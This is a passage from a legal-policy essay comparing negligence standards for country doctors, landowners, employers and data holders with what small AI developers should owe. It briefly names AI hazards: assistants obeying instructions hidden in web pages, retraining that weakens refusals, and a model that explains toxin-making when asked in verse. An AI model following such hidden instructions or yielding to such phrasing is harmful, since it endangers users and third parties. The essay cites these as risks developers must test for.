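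*The legal imperative for treating rare disorders* says English courts also take some account of budgets, at least in disputes about what medical equipment was available. But in *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (revisited in Serjeants' Inn's *Stretched Hospital*, 2020), the Court of Appeal did not accept a hospital's argument that it lacked resources. The hospital had been slow to find a doctor to deliver a second twin, though one judge could imagine events that would explain such a delay without any avoidable fault in the hospital's system. Capsticks' *resource issues likely to have a significant role* contrasts *Bull* with a 2001 case in which a hospital had no decompression chamber available for a diver with the bends. The law firm suggests that much depends on whether the complaint is about a large-scale decision, such as whether to pay for a chamber, or a small-scale one, such as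 how to get a doctor on duty to come when called.

Courts may also make allowances for emergencies. One of the judges in *Wilsher* said that a court should be slow to find negligence when a doctor in "battle conditions" has to do too many things at once. 39 Essex Chambers' *What standard of care should hospitals be held to* points out that this remark was not part of the binding decision, but according to *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions*, a court took a similar view of a busy emergency department in 2015. An AI developer could perhaps use this reasoning to defend its response to a sudden attack, but it would be a poor excuse for skipping tests before a launch, because the developer chose the date.

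### What happened when states changed the rule

States abandoned local standards at different times, so economists could study the effect. Frakes compared each state's use of various treatments and diagnostic procedures with the national rate, before and after the state required doctors to follow national standards. He estimated that the change closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap. If the national rate for an operation were 20 per thousand people and one state's rate were 30, a change of that size would bring the state's rate down to between 25 and 27. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015) found the same pattern in county surgery rates, with a stronger effect in rural counties.

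So the legal standard probably changes what small practitioners do, but that doesn't show that it makes patients safer. Convergence means only that doctors in different places behaved more alike, which in the example above meant doing fewer operations. If the national habit was wrong, doctors in some states changed for the worse.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) measured quality more directly, using indicators that included hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening, and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Quality rose substantially where the new legal standard demanded better care than before, but did not appear to fall where the new standard tolerated worse care. Caps on damages, which reduce what a careless doctor's victims can collect, had little measurable effect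 on quality. Frakes and Jena suggest that this is because a cap doesn't change the standard, which doctors mostly set themselves when they are judged by custom.

This evidence gives only moderate support for a demanding standard for small AI developers. Doctors may stay careful when the law demands less because they have years of training, a licence to lose and a patient in front of them. Many software companies have none of these, so the finding that quality did not fall under a laxer standard is weak support for relaxing the rules for start-ups. Medicine also had a well-established national practice for country doctors to move towards, whereas AI developers still disagree about which safety methods work.

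*The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* found that, under national standards, the total number of doctors did not change in regions that had started with relatively few surgical specialists, and the share of specialists there rose. Some had feared that these standards would drive doctors out of places that already had too few. A higher standard for skill does not necessarily push small practitioners out of a market, although a start-up can close more easily than a doctor can abandon a practice.

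### Knowing more than others

A national minimum does not settle what to expect of someone well above it. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, superior skill or knowledge can raise the care expected of a defendant. English law treats a defendant's above-ordinary knowledge in much the same way, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

Yet in *FB* the young doctor had spent six months in a children's department, and Jackson refused to raise the standard for her on that account. Perhaps the law treats general experience differently from knowledge of a particular danger. Suppose two developers release similar models that pass every published test, but one has found in private that its model will explain how to make a toxin if the request is in verse. That developer has to fix the flaw or hold the model back, while the other may have taken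 reasonable care without doing either. A two-person company that found the same flaw would have the same duty as a large laboratory, but large laboratories do more research and so will more often know of dangers that others don't.

This rule gives a company some reason not to test for risks. A national minimum of skill partly removes that reason, because a developer that skips a basic test already falls below the standard and gains nothing by not knowing the result. The reason remains for unusual tests that no court would have required. Often only the largest laboratories can run these tests, so the rule discourages testing most where the results would be most valuable.

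A contract can change the required level of skill. *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* left open whether clients who choose a professional for their experience can demand skill to match. A bank that hires a leading AI laboratory for its expertise might make that argument, but a stranger harmed by the bank's chatbot could not.

### Dividing an AI developer's duties

The case for judging small AI developers by local knowledge is weaker than it was for country doctors. An engineer in Pascagoula can read most new safety research on the same day as an engineer in San Francisco. A court that followed the Mississippi approach would therefore expect any company selling an AI product to know the well-publicised hazards of that type of product, such as that an assistant that reads web pages may follow instructions hidden in them, or that further training can weaken a model's refusals. The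 company would also have to run basic tests for these hazards and recognise a bad result. One competent engineer with a rented computer can do much of this. The court would not expect the company to know what a large laboratory has discovered but has not disclosed.

On the Mississippi approach, a jury could take differences in facilities into account. A start-up may lack the computing power for months of automated testing, a full-time red team (people who attack a model to find its flaws) or premises secure enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, involve both skill and facilities. Every developer should know not to leave a dangerous model's files on a shared drive with a weak password, but few can build premises that would keep out an intelligence service.

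Two reasons support a narrower allowance for facilities in AI than in medicine. First, Noxubee County's doctors could not rent a scanner over the internet, but a developer almost anywhere can rent computing power or hire remote testers. A start-up that says a facility is unavailable usually means it cannot afford it, and whether limited money is an excuse is a separate question from whether the facility is within reach. Second, a rural patient is often better off with a poorly equipped doctor than with none, while a stranger at risk from a badly tested model gets no such benefit.

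The nurses in Hilbun suggest a further restriction. A small developer that knows its monitoring is limited should compensate with cheap, definite rules. It might automatically suspend an account after a set number of dangerous requests instead of relying on an employee to notice a pattern at four in the morning. Like the order to phone about a pulse above 110, this precaution matters more because the staff are stretched.

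### What replaces referral?

A developer can send its model to outside testers, much as a country doctor can send a patient to a better-equipped hospital. Both of the Mississippi court's considerations apply well here. A developer can nearly always delay a release, so an emergency will rarely excuse skipping outside testing. Whether the testing is worth the expense depends on the product. It would add little for a cookery assistant and a great deal for a model that can help design viruses. The developer still has to know enough to choose the right testers and act on what they find, just as the country doctor has to recognise which patients need a scan.

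A start-up could also build on a model that a better-equipped company hosts on its own servers. The host can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, which nobody can do once the public has downloaded a copy. But the host may not know that the start-up's customers are children or hospital patients. Mississippi's doctors could not delegate their duty of care, and a similar rule for AI would leave the start-up responsible for the hazards of its own product. Relying on hosted models would also make small developers more dependent on large ones, and people who worry about concentration in the industry will dislike that.

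If neither arrangement makes the product reasonably safe, the developer may have to keep it off the market or release a less capable version. The comparison with medicine is least favorable to developers on this point, because a surgeon without an intensive care unit can reasonably go ahead with a risky operation if the patient will die without it, and few AI products have that justification. Some might come close, such as a diagnostic tool for a disease that large companies have ignored, and then a jury should weigh what patients would lose if the developer waited.

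## Landowners and employers: when limited means count

English law lets some defendants plead a shortage of money. The rule comes from disputes between neighbours, and the leading case concerned a fire on Allan Goldman's land in Western Australia. On 25 February 1961 lightning struck a 100-foot redgum there and set it alight in a fork 84 feet up, where nobody could deal with it. Goldman cleared the ground around the tree and sprayed the area with water, and the tree came down at midday the next day. He could have put the fire out with water that evening or early the following morning, but he preferred to let it burn itself out. On 1 March the air temperature reached 105°F and the wind strengthened. The fire revived, crossed his paddock and damaged his neighbours' properties.

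The trial judge held that Goldman had no duty to put out a fire he had not started. The High Court of Australia disagreed, and Goldman appealed to the Privy Council in London. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), the Privy Council held that occupiers of land must take care to remove or reduce hazards on it, even natural ones, that threaten a neighbour. The duty depends on whether the occupier knows about the hazard, can foresee what it may do, and can do something about it.

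Lord Wilberforce then considered how much an occupier has to do. He pointed out that an expense that is reasonable for one person may ruin another, and that an occupier like Goldman has had the danger "thrust upon him" without seeking or causing it. The standard should therefore be what it is reasonable to expect of that occupier in his individual circumstances. Less is expected of the infirm than of the able-bodied, and less of the owner of a small property than of someone with greater resources. A small owner who does what he can, and promptly asks his neighbour for help with the rest, may have done enough.

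This standard depends on the defendant's capacity, but Goldman still lost. His means were irrelevant because putting out the fire would have taken little effort and no money.

### Why the landowner gets an allowance

The English Court of Appeal adopted the rule in *Leakey v The National Trust* (1979). The Trust, a conservation charity, owned Burrow Mump, an unstable mound of earth above some houses. According to E-lawresources' *Leakey & Ors v National Trust*, the Trust had known of the danger since 1968, but its lawyers had advised that it would not be liable for natural slides. After the hot summer and wet autumn of 1976, Mrs Leakey saw a large crack in the bank above her house and offered to pay half the cost of making the bank safe. The Trust refused, and a few weeks later part of the bank came down. The court held the Trust liable.

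Lord Justice Megaw wrote that the test was what "the particular man – not the average man" could be expected to do. If the work was expensive, this depended partly on whether he could find the money. Megaw gave the example of a landowner whose stream floods the land next door. The landowner must keep the stream clear of silt and driftwood. But if only substantial works would stop the flooding, it might be enough to let the neighbours come in and do the works at their own expense, or to share the cost fairly.

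Counsel had warned that such a rule would cause trouble, presumably because courts would have to audit the parties' finances. Megaw replied that judges should assess means broadly, without examining anyone's bank account. This partly answers the old objection that a standard based on wealth would be too uncertain to apply. His approach works best when the difference in resources is obvious.

The allowance can also benefit defendants who aren't poor, as a landslip in Scarborough shows. Holbeck Hall was a four-star hotel on a cliff, and the borough council owned the land between it and the sea. In June 1993 the landslip carried away the lawn, and the ground under the hotel's seaward wing collapsed. The council knew the cliff was unstable and could foresee some damage, but not a disaster on that scale. According to Estates Gazette's *Holbeck Hall Hotel Ltd and another v Scarborough Borough Council*,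 the Court of Appeal held in 2000 that the council was not liable for damage it could have foreseen only after further geological investigation. It might also have been enough for the council to warn the hotel and share what it knew, without carrying out expensive works.

The court narrowed the duty because the council had done nothing to create the danger. Wilberforce had given the same reason for considering a defendant's means at all. A person who did not choose a risk has had no chance to save for it, insure against it or avoid it, so it seems unfair to demand a large sum from them when the risk arises.

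Nolan's *Varying the Standard of Care in Negligence* (2013) places *Goldman* and *Leakey* in a wider group of cases that relax the standard for defendants, a technique he considers useful. He also notes that most American states protect people who give unpaid medical help in an emergency unless they are grossly negligent. Like the landowners in *Goldman* and *Leakey*, these helpers did not choose the emergency.

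A large organisation can also argue that its resources are limited. In a 2013 case about floodwater from a road in Cornwall, the Court of Appeal accepted that judges should consider the resources of both sides, and that a public body has many competing demands on its money. The council still lost, according to Goudie's *Highways* (2013). The flood came from blocked drains, which the council had to keep clear for motorists anyway.

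### The woman under the leaking roof

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Abbahall Ltd v Smee* (2002) shows the limits of the rule most clearly. Elizabeth Smee owned the upper two floors and roof of a small building in west London, which she had acquired by squatting. She let the roof decay. Water leaked into Abbahall's business premises below, and masonry threatened to fall on visitors. Smee lived on state benefits. The trial judge thought she could raise some money on the flat, which was said to be worth about £250,000, but because her means were limited he ordered her to pay only a quarter of the repair costs.

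The Court of Appeal raised her share to half. Mr Justice Munby accepted that a defendant's means could matter in cases like *Goldman*, but not here, because "she is choosing to live in a property she cannot afford". He asked whether, if means did count, her share would go up if she won the lottery, and whether Abbahall would have to pay more whenever a prosperous neighbour moved out and an idle one moved in.

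An AI company's means can change just as abruptly. If a large company bought a five-person start-up, a standard based on means would require more care the next day for the same model with the same users, and the people at risk would not know that anything had changed.

Smee paid only half because the roof protected Abbahall's premises as well as her own. A stranger injured by an AI product has usually not benefited from it in this way, so the case does not support a developer asking its victims to share the cost of safety.

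### Employers and "reasonably practicable"

Employers choose their business, and British workplace law treats them more strictly than landowners. The central phrase is "reasonably practicable", and its classic definition comes from a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. *So Far as is Reasonably Practicable* recounts that an unsupported section of an underground road gave way and killed a miner named Edwards. Only about half of the road had proper supports.

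CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to secure the roof and sides of roads in the mine. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. To do so, the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and show that the two were grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

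The National Coal Board argued in its defence that shoring up every road in every mine in the country would be prohibitively expensive, but the case did not depend on that total cost. If it had, the largest employer would always have had the best excuse, because its total bill would be the biggest. An AI company with fifty products could make the same mistake by multiplying the price of a safeguard by fifty and comparing the result with the danger from one product.

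The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this definition. Its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously not be.

This is more demanding than the Hand formula, under which a developer could leave out a $2 million safeguard that prevented only $500,000 of expected harm. To leave it out, a British employer would have to show that a cost of four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and HSE expects a larger disproportion when the initial risk is greater.

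An employer's ability to pay does not appear among the factors in the guide. If a decision needs a formal analysis, inspectors express the sacrifice as a sum of money, so a £50,000 machine guard should count as £50,000 whether a village workshop or a car manufacturer has to buy it. The employer's size can still affect the answer. A guard that protects one part-time worker prevents less harm than a guard that protects forty people on three shifts, and the workshop may be able to leave it out for that reason. (HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, but a strict comparison of risk and cost has been the legal test for much longer.)

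HSE gives small firms some protection regardless of their finances. It tells inspectors not to enforce a very high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. Some firms go further than the law requires because they want to be the best at everything, or because they have promised their staff extra controls. An AI regulator could likewise decline to require elaborate tests merely because the largest laboratories run them. For a new technology with no established good practice, HSE expects employers to follow existing practice as far as it goes and then consider what else they can do. It presumes that they will take those further measures.

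### George, Elaine and the price of coal

The landowner and the employer differ in whether they chose the risk. In *Egalitarianism as Justification*, the legal scholar Keren-Paz (2003) makes a more ambitious argument, that wealth should affect the standard of care even when the defendant did choose the risk. He illustrates it with a story about two neighbours.

George earns $1,000 a month and has a sick and hungry daughter. He heats his house with cheap coal, which costs him $200 a month. His neighbour Elaine earns $18,000 a month, and the smoke costs her $900 a month. Cleaner coal would prevent that loss, but it would cost George $800 a month. Under the Hand formula he is negligent, because he could have prevented a $900 loss by spending an extra $600. But the extra $600 is 60 per cent of his income, while Elaine's loss is only 5 per cent of hers.

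Keren-Paz then reverses the example. Elaine burns the cheap coal and causes George a loss of $600 a month, which she could prevent by spending another $900. Under the formula she may now carry on, although she would barely notice the expense and George loses most of his income. Keren-Paz thinks both results are wrong, because George acted reasonably and Elaine did not.

Keren-Paz offers three grounds for this. First, a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a law concerned with people's needs should consider how hard a cost is to bear as well as its amount. Second, fairness requires the law to place equal burdens on people, and he argues that burdens of equal dollar value are not equal when one person has far less. Third, how blameworthy someone is for failing to take a precaution depends partly on how much they would have had to give up to take it.

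Keren-Paz wants courts to consider a defendant's means when they set the standard of care, so that a poor defendant such as George does no wrong by not taking a precaution that would be a crushing expense. Courts can already spare a careless defendant by finding that he owed no duty of care, but Keren-Paz regards that as excusing a wrong.

Supporters of corrective justice, the view that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the wrongs they do, reject this. According to Keren-Paz, its leading theorists disagree about what makes an act wrongful but agree that courts should ignore the distribution of wealth. Elaine has lost $900 however much George earns, and Holmes made much the same point about the clumsy man.

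Keren-Paz replies that nobody can tell whether an act was wrong by looking only at the victim's loss. A police officer who fires a gun in a busy street endangers everyone nearby, but isn't negligent if the aim is to stop a killing spree. The officer's purpose has to count. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to measure the burden of a precaution in dollars or in hardship. George's case is persuasive largely because he has to heat his house. If he were burning cheap coal to run a sauna business, his low income would be a much weaker excuse.

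An economist might object that letting George continue costs Elaine $900 a month to save him $600. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994, in an article that Keren-Paz cites, that the income tax redistributes money more efficiently than legal rules do. A tax credit would help every poor family, while a lower standard of care helps only those who happen to cause damage, and their neighbors pay for it. Keren-Paz answers that adding up dollars ignores how much more each dollar matters to the poor. He is right that $600 could easily mean more to George than $900 means to Elaine, but this does not show that negligence law is the best way to help him.

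Elaine could also pay the extra $600 for George's clean coal and still be $300 better off. Wilberforce described a similar solution, in which the small owner calls on his neighbour for help, and Megaw suggested sharing the cost. Courts can require less of a poor landowner partly because the neighbour knows about the danger and can pay to remove it. The potential victims of an AI model may be millions of people who have never heard of it. They can't pool their money to buy the developer a safeguard, so if the law excuses the developer, probably nobody will take the precaution.

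### Companies with investors

Even readers who side with George should hesitate to extend the argument to a start-up, because a company has no family to support. When it buys a safeguard, the money comes from shareholders, customers, or employees who might otherwise have had a raise. The shareholders may be venture capital funds with stakes in dozens of other companies, and they ordinarily lose no more than they invested. A $600,000 safeguard may put the start-up out of business without leaving anyone connected with it in George's position.

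There are exceptions. Some founders put their own savings into a company, and someone who adapts a model as a hobby may be poor. But a court following Keren-Paz would have to look at the people behind the company, since a billionaire may own a small company and pension funds that hold teachers' savings may own a large one.

It would also have to compare the defendant with the victim, which start-ups might not like. Suppose a developer with $5 million skips a $50,000 test, and its chatbot gives a pensioner advice that costs her $30,000. The developer is small compared with a frontier laboratory, but it is the richer party here, like Elaine. On Keren-Paz's reasoning, it may have to buy the test even if the expected harm is less than $50,000. A start-up would benefit from his approach mainly when the victim was richer, such as a bank that used its software.

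Developers must choose precautions before they know whom they will injure. A landowner can see whose house is at the bottom of the slope, but a company that releases a model to the public would have to guess the average wealth of its future victims. Most people have less money than most companies, so an egalitarian standard would usually raise the care required of AI developers, including many small ones.

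A better argument for some small developers is that their products are valuable. Keren-Paz notes that courts in England and Israel consider the social value of a risky activity, as does an older American restatement of tort law. It may be reasonable to tolerate some risk from a cheap tool that helps deaf children learn to read, but that would be equally true if a trillion-dollar company had made it.

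### Which line fits an AI developer?

A developer that trains a model and sells access to it is much closer to the mine owner than to Goldman, because nobody thrusts the model on the developer. It chooses the product and the launch date, and it can raise more money first or build something less dangerous. Limited means should not lower the standard for such a company, for the reason Munby gave about the flat.

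The employer's rule is hardest on a small company that wants to do something very dangerous, but it gives that company a reason to find money for safety before it starts. If the law made allowances for limited means, the company's investors would have a reason to spend the money on something else.

### A danger in someone else's model

Many companies use models that other people trained. A start-up might build a homework helper on an open model and then discover that the model gives detailed advice on self-harm when a pupil phrases a question a certain way. The start-up did not create the flaw and may not be able to remove it.

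That makes little difference for the start-up's own product. The start-up chose to put this model in front of children, so it should filter the answers or switch models, or withdraw the product if it can do neither. Its position is weaker still if its own changes made the model less safe. The High Court of Australia thought that a hazard of a different character arose when Goldman's burning tree came down, and the Privy Council blamed him for the fresh risk he created by letting it burn out. A company that retrains a model and weakens its refusals has likewise created a new danger.

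The start-up has a better claim to the landowner's allowance for copies of the model that other companies are using. Nearly Legal's *Measuring a measured duty* (2010) describes the closest comparison, a flood in Rochdale. The council had sold part of its playing fields to a housebuilder, Barratt, which negligently blocked a drainage ditch and culvert. Water then ran off the council's remaining land and flooded three homes. The only practical solution was to build a catch pit on the council's land and pipe the water to a sewer, at considerable cost.

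The trial judge ordered the council to pay £30,000 on account of damages, apparently reasoning that it had to carry out and pay for the works. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far. The council had a duty to cooperate, which meant letting the homeowners onto its land free of charge and helping them get the necessary consents. It did not have to pay the whole cost, since Barratt had caused the problem and by the end of the trial was clearly liable for it.

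By analogy, the start-up should promptly tell the model's original developer about the flaw, share the prompts that trigger it, and perhaps help test a repair. It should not have to pay for retraining the model. This duty would cost so little that even a two-person company could rarely cite lack of money as a reason for not reporting the flaw.

The council's duty depended on the circumstances, and it mattered that someone else could pay. An open model may come from an anonymous uploader or a company that has since closed, so a company that later finds a flaw in it may have nobody else to fix it. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the council might have had to carry out the works itself, so the case does not settle how much more a company must do in that position. Lack of money would be a more justifiable defence there than anywhere else in AI development, because the company would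 be paying to remove a danger it neither created nor profited from.

A website that hosts thousands of models for download is in a different position. It chose that business, but strangers upload the dangerous models. Once it knows that a particular model is dangerous, taking down the file requires about as little effort as spraying a fallen tree with water, and being small is no excuse for leaving it up. It is harder to say whether the site has to look for dangerous models. The Scarborough council did not have to commission a geological survey, but it could not have ignored a defect that a reasonable landowner would have seen. On that approach, a small site would not need to run expensive tests on every upload, but it should read the complaints it receives and notice when an uploader advertises a model as having no safeguards.

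## Data security: size as a written factor in reasonableness

English landowners get an allowance for limited means because they did not choose the danger. American data-security law includes size as a written factor even for companies that choose to collect sensitive records. It is therefore the closest existing model for a rule that lets a small AI developer do less, although its allowance for size is narrower than it sounds.

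Clinics, hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them must follow the Security Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). eCFR's *Security standards* requires an organisation choosing its security measures to consider its size, complexity and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost of the measures, and how likely and serious the risks to its records are.

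The Hand formula already weighs cost and risk, so it isn't obvious what size adds. Size seems mostly to stand in for complexity. Software that restricts each employee to certain files would achieve little in a three-person clinic where everyone needs every record, but in a hospital with 5,000 staff it would stop most of them from reading about patients they never treat. The clinic can leave the software out because it has little use for it, whether or not it could afford it. "Capabilities" is a broader term, and a clinic might argue that it covers a shortage of money or expertise.

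Other duties stay the same at every size. Each organisation must protect all its electronic health records against threats it can reasonably anticipate and make sure its staff comply. HHS labels specific measures "required" or "addressable". Analysing risks and backing up data are required of everyone. Encrypting stored records is addressable, so a clinic must do it if that is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it isn't, the clinic must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable. A clinic whose old scanner cannot encrypt images might disconnect the machine from the internet, lock the room and record the decision.

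A serious risk can cancel out the effect of size. A small HIV clinic has more reason to encrypt than an optician with the same staff and budget, because a leak could do its patients much more harm.

### Counting customers instead of revenue

Outside health care, the main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair" business practices in most industries. Its test, quoted in Willkie's *FTC Finds Harm in LabMD Data Security Practices* (2016), is whether security is reasonable given the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of available tools. A small firm can argue for a simpler programme, but the test does not list measures that small firms may safely skip.

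The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers financial businesses such as tax preparers and cheque cashers, is more definite. It applies to firms of every size, as Wyrick Robbins' *Not Just for Auto Dealers* points out. In *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), the FTC added detailed requirements for areas such as access controls, authentication and encryption, but exempted firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from four provisions, listed in CustomsMobile's *Exceptions*. An exempt firm does not need a written risk assessment, a written incident response plan or an annual report to the board from its head of security. It also does not have to monitor its systems continuously or run regular penetration tests, in which experts try to break in. It must still assess its risks, encrypt customer information, train its staff, require more than a password to log in, and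 match its security programme to the sensitivity of the information.

This threshold depends on how many people the firm could harm. A tax preparer who works alone but has 6,000 clients on file is not exempt, while a wealthy adviser with 200 clients is. The threshold also gives firms a useful incentive to delete records. A firm with records on 5,200 people can qualify for the exemption by deleting 300 old ones, which makes those 300 people safer. Shrinking to get under a revenue threshold does not necessarily make anyone safer.

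New York's SHIELD Act of 2019, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Data security protections*, requires any business with computerised private information about a New York resident to maintain reasonable safeguards. A business can comply by running a programme with the kinds of safeguards listed in the statute, such as appointing a coordinator, training employees, testing key controls and destroying data it no longer needs. A small business needs only reasonable safeguards that suit its size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of the personal information it collects. A small gym that stores members' fingerprints would therefore need more protection than a florist that keeps a few card numbers.

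Under New York's SHIELD Act, a business counts as small if it meets any one of three tests: fewer than 50 employees, less than $3 million in revenue in each of the last three financial years, or less than $5 million in assets. A 40-person AI company with $1 billion in revenue would therefore be a small business, and so would a 300-person start-up that had not yet sold anything. The sensitivity of the data would still count against both companies, but a similar definition in a rule for AI risks treating wealthy developers as small, because small AI teams can earn or raise a great deal of money. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so victims of a breach cannot sue under it.

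### The laboratory with LimeWire

LabMD was a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) recounts that in 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager shared the contents of a documents folder on a network where two to five million people were logged in at any given time. From July 2007 to May 2008 the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

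The security company Tiversa found and downloaded the file in February 2008. It then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD removed LimeWire but refused to buy anything, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

LabMD had firewalls, antivirus software, password controls, security training and inspections. But the FTC alleged in 2013 that the training was inadequate, that some computers ran operating systems their makers no longer supported, and that nobody had tested the network for weaknesses or stopped employees from installing programs they did not need.

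An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD in 2015 because there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision the next year. According to Cooley's *FTC Commissioners Find LabMD's Failure to Implement Data Security Practices "Unfair"* (2016), they reasoned that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if it is unlikely. They also considered the exposure of medical information an injury in itself. In their view, patients could not have protected themselves, since most did not know their doctors had sent samples to LabMD. The commissioners gave little weight to the lack of complaints because LabMD had never told patients about the exposure.

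LabMD's small size apparently did not help it, because the commissioners thought relatively cheap measures, such as training employees and limiting what they could install, would have reduced the risk. For the same reason, Goldman's means did not affect his liability for the fire on his land.

By then LabMD had stopped operating and had almost no assets, but it still had a computer system with data on about 750,000 people, and the commissioners thought it might reopen. It was tiny by most measures, yet it could have harmed as many people as a large company.

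The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "appropriate to respondent's size and complexity", its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The appeals court set the order aside. Judge Tjoflat thought the FTC had in effect borrowed its standard from negligence law, and he assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent. But he objected that the order did not identify anything LabMD had to stop doing.

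Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had not adopted some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would disagree. The judge could not determine from the order which expert was right. If the judge added *x* to the order and the FTC then asked for *y*, the court would be helping to run the company. LabMD could face penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

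### What a small firm can learn from "reasonable"

Reasonableness is still usable in a negligence case after *LabMD*, because the jury looks back at one accident and may believe whichever expert is more convincing. By contrast, punishing a company for contempt requires clear and convincing proof that it disobeyed an order. The problem in *LabMD* was that the order used "reasonable" as an instruction. This matters for small firms because, before anything has gone wrong, they need instructions most.

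The FTC's commissioners believed their complaints, decisions and settlements had given companies adequate guidance. They had brought more than 50 data-security cases since 2002. A lawyer would charge a bank and a small laboratory about the same to read them all, so a flexible standard can cost a small firm more, relative to its revenue, than a plain list of measures, even if the list is slightly stricter. The FTC published a short guide with ten principles only in June 2015, seven years after LabMD removed LimeWire.

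Court decisions add little because nearly every company settles. As of 2016, Cooley counted only two companies that had contested the FTC's power to treat poor data security as unfair, LabMD and the hotel company Wyndham. LabMD wound down in early 2014, which Cooley attributes to the cost of the fight and the damage to its reputation. It won its appeal four years later. LabMD's experience may persuade other small firms to settle regardless of the merits of their case.

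*LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal*, a 2018 Debevoise note, pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements had similar wording and suggested that future orders might have to address specific failings. But a year later, New York's legislature used almost the same wording in the SHIELD Act's standard for small businesses. That wording is easier to defend as a general duty than as an order to one company. A small business that wants more certainty can also follow the longer list meant for larger businesses.

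HIPAA's addressable measures are a better compromise. They leave open whether a clinic must encrypt, but require it to consider encryption, decide, and record its reasons. A clinic with no security department can manage this, though the process can become mere paperwork if nobody checks whether the reasons are good.

### Why breach figures do not settle the matter

The usual counts of breaches are poorly suited to showing whether small firms have more breaches than large ones, or whether a size-sensitive standard is the cause, because they focus on breaches that affect at least 500 people. HHS's proposed rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), cites "alarming growth" in reported breaches of that size. Under a 2023 amendment, the Federal Trade Commission also requires financial firms to report breaches that involve 500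 or more consumers.

Counts like these leave out the smallest organisations. Suppose 1,000 clinics have 400 patients each, ten hospitals have 40,000 each, and each organisation has a 10% chance per year of a breach that exposes all its records. On average, 100 clinics and one hospital will have a breach each year. A count of breaches affecting at least 500 people will include only the hospital, although the clinics together exposed as many patients.

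A complete count of breaches would still be hard to interpret. Large organisations have more computers to attack and more valuable data to steal, but they are also more likely to notice an intrusion. LabMD took LimeWire off the billing manager's computer only after an outsider contacted the company. Small firms might report fewer breaches because they were safer or because they were not looking for them.

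Isolating the effect of the legal standard is even harder. Frakes could compare doctors in different states, but HIPAA's size factor applies nationwide, so there is no similar group of American clinics under a uniform standard. The Safeguards Rule's 5,000-consumer threshold is more promising, because a researcher could compare firms that hold records on slightly fewer than 5,000 consumers with firms that hold slightly more. Both must report breaches involving 500 or more consumers. But this comparison would test only the four provisions from which smaller firms are exempt, and careful firms might delete records to qualify for the exemption.

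The breach figures show a growing problem, but not that leniency towards small firms caused it. The case for or against size as a factor therefore has to rest mainly on reasoning about incentives.

### From flexible factors to fixed minimums

The FTC's 2021 amendments, now in force, moved the Safeguards Rule towards fixed minimum measures. In January 2025 HHS proposed a similar change to the Security Rule. It would make nearly all the addressable measures mandatory, with limited exceptions, and require encryption and multi-factor authentication. HHS argued that investigators kept finding the same deficiencies, that existing guides were not instructive enough, and that small and rural providers need strong security too.

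Fixed minimums are clearer, but their cost weighs more heavily on small providers. If an annual test costs $10,000, a clinic with 2,000 patients pays $5 per patient, while a hospital group with 200,000 pays five cents. A hospital's larger network would cost more to test, though probably not a hundred times more. HHS estimated that its proposal would cost the industry $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, according to HIPAA Journal, which expected the burden to be greatest for small and rural providers.

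The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and in December 2025 a coalition of about 100 health care organisations asked HHS to withdraw it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has since moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks a substantially revised version is the most likely outcome. HHS confirms that the flexible 2003 rule, as amended, remains in effect.

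Some of the proposed minimums are also not fully fixed. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents makers of health-record software, objects that HHS would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. It says organisations would have to guess what compliance means, and it wants HHS to name a federal programme that publishes security practices for health care organisations of all sizes.

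### Small developers with dangerous models

A small AI developer can hold a dangerous model, just as LabMD held 750,000 people's records. Staff and revenue are poor guides to the possible harm in both cases, so a rule that mentions size also has to mention the danger, as all four American data-security rules do in some form. The closest AI equivalent of sensitive data is a dangerous capability, such as writing computer worms.

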